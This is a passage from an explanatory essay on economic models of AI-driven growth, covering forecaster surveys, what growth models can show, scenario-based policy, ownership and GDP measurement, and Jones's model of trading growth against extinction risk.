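Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, but even when they assumed it, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only 1 percentage point higher. Under the formula based on Jones and Tonetti's work, with σ = 0.3, growth of 3.5 percent implies that firms automate about 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, hardly faster than the 1.7 percent since 1950. That is surprisingly slow for a world where machines have been able to do most work as cheaply as people for two decades. The economists' most common reason for expecting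 modest growth was slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the median economist gave a range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the late 2040s, with a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Some AI experts forecast growth far above 10 percent.

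Contrary to Cunningham's view, Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. The disagreement was also larger within each group than between groups. But only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The AI experts who took part may be more moderate than those whose predictions attract attention, which could partly explain why the results differ from Cunningham's compilation.

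AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. This is a reason to raise the 14 percent. Raising it would change economists' growth forecasts little, though, because even if they were certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for this decade would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

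### Why the two sides do not converge

Discussion has not brought forecasters who disagree about AI closer together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. The organisers had them exchange arguments and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median was still 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case in terms that side accepted, and their forecasts also did not converge.

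The article, written by someone who doubts that growth will explode, treats both sides' arguments as weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its view. People therefore stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI.

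Suppose both groups see evidence that is three times as likely if growth is going to explode as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, someone who starts at 2.5 percent should move to about 7 percent, and someone who starts at 25 percent should move to 50 percent. The gap between them grows from 22.5 points to about 43, even though both have updated correctly. To bring the sceptic to 50 percent, the evidence would have to be 39 times as likely if an explosion were coming, and no growth model or year of productivity data has provided evidence nearly that strong.

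## What a model result establishes and what the models leave out

No growth model could provide evidence that strong on its own, because its results are conditional on its assumptions. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, describe a model as a story with an exact structure, which an economist uses to deduce what certain assumptions would lead to. If people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and each machine can build one more a year, output eventually grows by 15 percent a year. No data could refute that statement, because data can only show how closely an actual economy resembles the one in the story.

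### Approximations and caricatures

Gibbard and Varian distinguish two uses of economic models. An approximation is meant to be close to reality. An economist who explains American growth with the Solow model claims that its assumptions are close enough to the truth for its conclusions to be roughly true. A caricature exaggerates one feature so that its effect is easy to see. The formula Y = a·K + b·L is a caricature that treats machines and workers as interchangeable in every job. They never will be, but the formula shows what happens to an economy that can build its own workers.

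Accuracy matters less in a deliberately simplified model, but its conclusion should still hold in models that simplify differently. One conclusion that holds up fairly well is that growth becomes much faster once machines can do all the work, provided that the machines are cheap and people save enough. It holds when machines and workers are perfect substitutes, when tasks are complements but machines can do all of them, and when land is fixed but earns a small share of income. The conclusion that output reaches infinity is less robust, since a fixed supply of land is enough to rule it out.

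The economist Milton Friedman argued that only the accuracy of a model's predictions matters, however unrealistic its assumptions. Gibbard and Varian object that when economists use models to extrapolate to new situations, as they often do, they need some reason to think the conclusions are accurate *because* the assumptions are. Transformative AI is such a situation. The Solow model fits a century of American growth partly because nobody could manufacture workers. If that changes, the model's past fit is no longer a reason to trust it.

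### Showing that something is possible

Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) examines Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when only a third of a coin's neighbours had to match for it to stay put, the two kinds soon split into sharply separate areas. On the most cautious reading, the model shows only that mild preferences *could* produce strong segregation, but that is enough to refute the claim that strong segregation must come from strong prejudice.

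Growth models contain similar counterexamples. In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, automation continues forever while growth and income shares stay constant, so continued automation does not have to lead to explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can look ordinary for 75 years and then become explosive, so a long record of steady growth does not rule out explosive growth later.

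Concluding that an outcome is likely, and not just possible, takes a further step, which Sugden compares to expecting segregation in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore and Philadelphia. This step is safer the more the model's world resembles one that could exist. The model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what people know about causes. Parts of GATE do poorly by this standard, because its planner knows in advance that AI will be able to do everything, and its software does physical work without robots. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation is more believable because it mostly extends past trends, but that alone doesn't make it likely.

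### Finding what two people disagree about

A model can also turn a vague disagreement into a specific one. Suppose Anna expects income per person to grow by 3 percent a year in the 2030s and Ben expects 10 percent. Both accept the approximation from Jones and Tonetti's work that growth is 0.5 percent plus x/(1−σ), where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. Anna puts σ at 0.3, so her forecast implies that x is 1.75 percent. Ben puts σ at 0.5, so his implies that x is 4.75 percent.

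Anna's forecast would rise to only 4 percent if she adopted Ben's σ, but to 7.3 percent if she adopted his x instead. They therefore disagree mainly about the pace of automation. Over ten years, machines would take over 16 percent of today's human tasks at Anna's pace and 39 percent at Ben's.

Now suppose that both expect AI to be *able* to do half of those tasks by the end of the decade. Anna then thinks firms will use it for about a third of what it can do, and Ben thinks about three quarters. They disagree about how much firms will use AI, not about what it will be able to do. An impressive new AI system should not change Anna's mind much, but a few years of data on how quickly firms hand over tasks to AI could. Most of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues found among experts was of this kind.

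Other people disagree mostly about timing. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers compare when they expect milestones such as sustained GDP growth above 5 percent, and some of their timelines differ by a factor of two or three. In Anna and Ben's terms, the researchers disagree about when x will be high enough for such growth.

This method works only if both people accept the same equations. If Ben's real reason is that AI will improve its own software, neither x nor σ describes his view well, and he and Anna need a model that includes that feedback loop.

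### Planning for several scenarios

Governments have to act before such disagreements are settled. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) advises them to handle this uncertainty as an investor would, by not betting everything on one outcome. He uses three scenarios from his work with Suh: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in 5 years. He gives each a probability above 10 percent. Policymakers would check how taxes, welfare programmes and financial rules perform in each scenario and reform those that fail. They would also watch AI benchmarks, investment, adoption and the labour market for signs of which scenario is closest to reality.

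A simplified tax system shows how this could work. When labour's share of income is 60 percent, a 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of GDP, and so does an 18 percent tax on all income. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030, the two taxes still raise almost the same amount. In their extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher but total wages are unchanged, so the wage tax raises only 13.6 percent of GDP, while the tax on all income still raises 18 percent. The difference would cover about half the cost of compensating cognitive workers for their losses.

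Switching to the broader tax therefore does little harm if AI has modest effects and helps a lot if it has extreme ones. But a tax on capital income may discourage saving, and wages in the extreme scenario depend heavily on how much capital savers provide. Even when using scenarios, policymakers would have to weigh that drawback against the probability of the extreme one. A policy that works in every scenario can also fail for a reason that none of them includes.

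Policy also affects which path the economy takes. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says the company's scenarios "are not predetermined".

### Objections to the models

The equations in a growth model rule out some combinations of beliefs. For example, nobody can consistently hold that tasks are complements, that people will always do a tenth of today's human tasks without getting better at them, and that output will grow by 30 percent a year forever. A common complaint is that growth models are flexible enough to give any answer, and Anthropic's scenario explorer does show higher growth when users enter larger numbers. But Aydinonat's *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices* treats models as arguments, and a critic of an argument can be asked which premise is wrong.

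The complaint is fairer when researchers can choose premises to suit the result. Sugden similarly distrusts models whose assumptions do not fit together naturally. It is useful to check whether a number comes from data or from the modeller. Jones and Tonetti used economy-wide data to set the speed of machines' improvement in their slow simulation, but assumed it in their fast one.

Critics also object to false precision, which is more serious the closer a result is to a threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is 9 percent a year if D, the measure of increasing returns, is 0.90, and 32 percent if D is 0.97. Nobody can measure D that accurately, so the long-run figure means very little. By contrast, it hardly matters whether infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 1 percent or 2, because the effect is small either way.

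A third objection is that totals such as K and L hide the institutions that decide how people use technology. *Lab vs. Life* discusses the view that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity, whose effects will come gradually. Modellers can reply that institutions enter the equations as a slower pace of automation or as tasks that only people may do. Suppose σ is 0.3, labour earns 60 percent of income, and the law reserves some of today's human tasks for people. If it reserves 5 percent of them, unlimited machines for everything else could still raise output 90-fold. If it reserves 30 percent, the limit is about sevenfold, equivalent to average growth of about 6.7 percent a year over 30 years. The calculation shows how much such laws would matter, but the model does not predict which laws a country will pass.

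Finally, nearly all the parameter estimates come from a world without transformative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that relevant data are scarce and see this as a reason to rely on theory, which can draw on more general regularities from the past. Another response is to calculate how much a parameter would have to change to produce a given outcome. For automated research alone to cause runaway growth, AI would have to roughly triple the economy-wide return to research, λ/(1−φ). The existing estimate can't settle whether AI will do that, but it shows how large a change anyone who expects runaway growth by this route needs to explain.

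### Demand, politics and ownership

Most of the models assume that firms can sell everything they produce, an assumption Moll and Imas question. In the Solow model, people's savings automatically become new machines. Suppose instead that output is 100 and people save 25, a quarter of their income, but firms want to buy only 15 worth of machines. Ten units of output then go unsold, so firms cut production and incomes fall. In the simplest textbook account, this continues until output is 60, when people save only 15. Lower interest rates or government spending could close the gap much earlier.

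Politics is harder to add to the models, which hold laws constant even as wages collapse or a few owners become immensely rich. Voters would surely react to such changes. The models also tend to leave out rivalry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that companies and countries may race to build more capable AI because other people bear much of the safety risk. A race could bring fast growth sooner, but an accident could lead to rules that stop that growth.

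Ownership can matter more to most people than the growth rate. Suppose all households earn the same wages, but a tenth of them own 80 percent of the capital. With a labour share of 60 percent, the other nine tenths receive 62 percent of total income. If output doubles and the labour share falls to 10 percent, they receive 27 percent of the doubled total, so their income falls by about 13 percent. If every household owned the same amount of capital, everyone's income would double. A model with one typical household gives the same growth path in both cases.

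Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats ownership as part of how an economy produces, rather than something for governments to correct afterwards. Concentrated ownership could also give a few companies or countries political power, which they could use to protect their position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this among the open questions for economists.

### Benefits that GDP does not record

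GDP values goods and services at their prices, so a free service usually adds nothing to GDP. Suppose a family spends $1,000 a year on a tutor, then switches to an equally good free AI tutor and spends the money on a holiday instead. The family now has both the lessons and the holiday, but GDP is unchanged. Productivity statistics miss the gain too, because they are based on GDP.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest measuring such benefits with large online experiments, in which people's choices reveal how much a free service is worth to them. This would help measure the value of free tutors and doctors, but Ruan argues that people's choices can mislead once AI systems influence what people want. Output could also rise while health, trust or people's control over their own lives declined. Growth above 30 percent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to transform people's lives.

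### Growth against the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) adds one missing element, the chance that AI kills everyone. In the first version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a chance x of extinction. (In the example of Anna and Ben, x was the pace of automation.) Society chooses how many years to use AI. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk happen at once, and that the survivors' consumption stays constant afterward.

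The choice depends on the value of a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Write v for this multiple and g for the growth rate. One more year of AI adds g to consumption and puts x·v at risk, so society should continue as long as

x·v < g, or v < g/x

With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, g/x is 10. Society starts at v = 6, so it should use AI until it is rich enough for v to reach 10.

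How long that takes depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises by one whenever the logarithm of consumption does. To add four, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. If η is 2, v equals 7·c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years. The table gives the best length of time and the total chance of extinction that comes with it. Jones does not report results for a risk of 0.5 percent, so that column is calculated from his formula.

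| η | Risk of 0.5% a year | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 140 years, 50% | 40 years, 33% | do not start |
| 2 | 11 years, 5% | 4.5 years, 4% | do not start |
| 3 | 5.7 years, 3% | 2.4 years, 2% | do not start |

With logarithmic utility, society in the model accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. If AI is made safer, society accepts a higher total risk because it uses AI for much longer. If the annual risk of extinction is 2 percent, society should not start using AI at all, whatever the value of η, because the risk must be below g/6, or about 1.7 percent.

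Poorer people have more to gain. If η is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of only 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year for the same growth. People could therefore disagree about using AI even if they agreed about its risks and benefits.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

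| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 percent. The wellbeing that consumption can provide has an upper limit in this case, and at v = 6 the average American already has six sevenths of it. If consumption would not otherwise grow, reaching that limit immediately would justify a risk of one seventh, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the justifiable risk to 7 percent.

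The decision therefore hardly depends on whether AI leads to 10 percent growth or a singularity. Two economists who disagree completely about σ could still accept nearly the same risk if they agree that η is at least 2.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more, because this limit does not apply to them. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year in addition to the death rate. If AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, the total discount falls from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, and a constant stream of future wellbeing becomes worth a third more. That alone justifies a risk of 25 percent. Most of the 29 percent in the table therefore comes from longer lives rather than growth.

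Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and η at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, because more is at stake. If AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. That figure depends on adding up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, including the larger population that results from longer lives.

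Jones says the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent are made up and does not offer the model as an answer to whether society should stop AI. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is much worse than that and would accept less risk. Society might also do better to wait while researchers make AI safer. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* adds that it is "a big if" whether society can make this decision collectively.

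### Adopting AI gradually

In Jones's model, society knows the risk before it chooses, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that can learn about the risks over time and adopt the technology in one sector after another. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. In the published version, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Faster improvement raises the benefits, but it also raises the damage if something goes wrong. Firms that do not pay for all the damage they cause have too little reason to slow their adoption.

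Gans (2024) warns that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay adoption too much. He cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that legal liability would be extended. Caution can also slow learning if some harms appear only when people use a technology. An article in Project Syndicate recommends small experiments that reveal harms early enough to limit the damage. That should work for harms that start small, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. It would help much less with extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the result.
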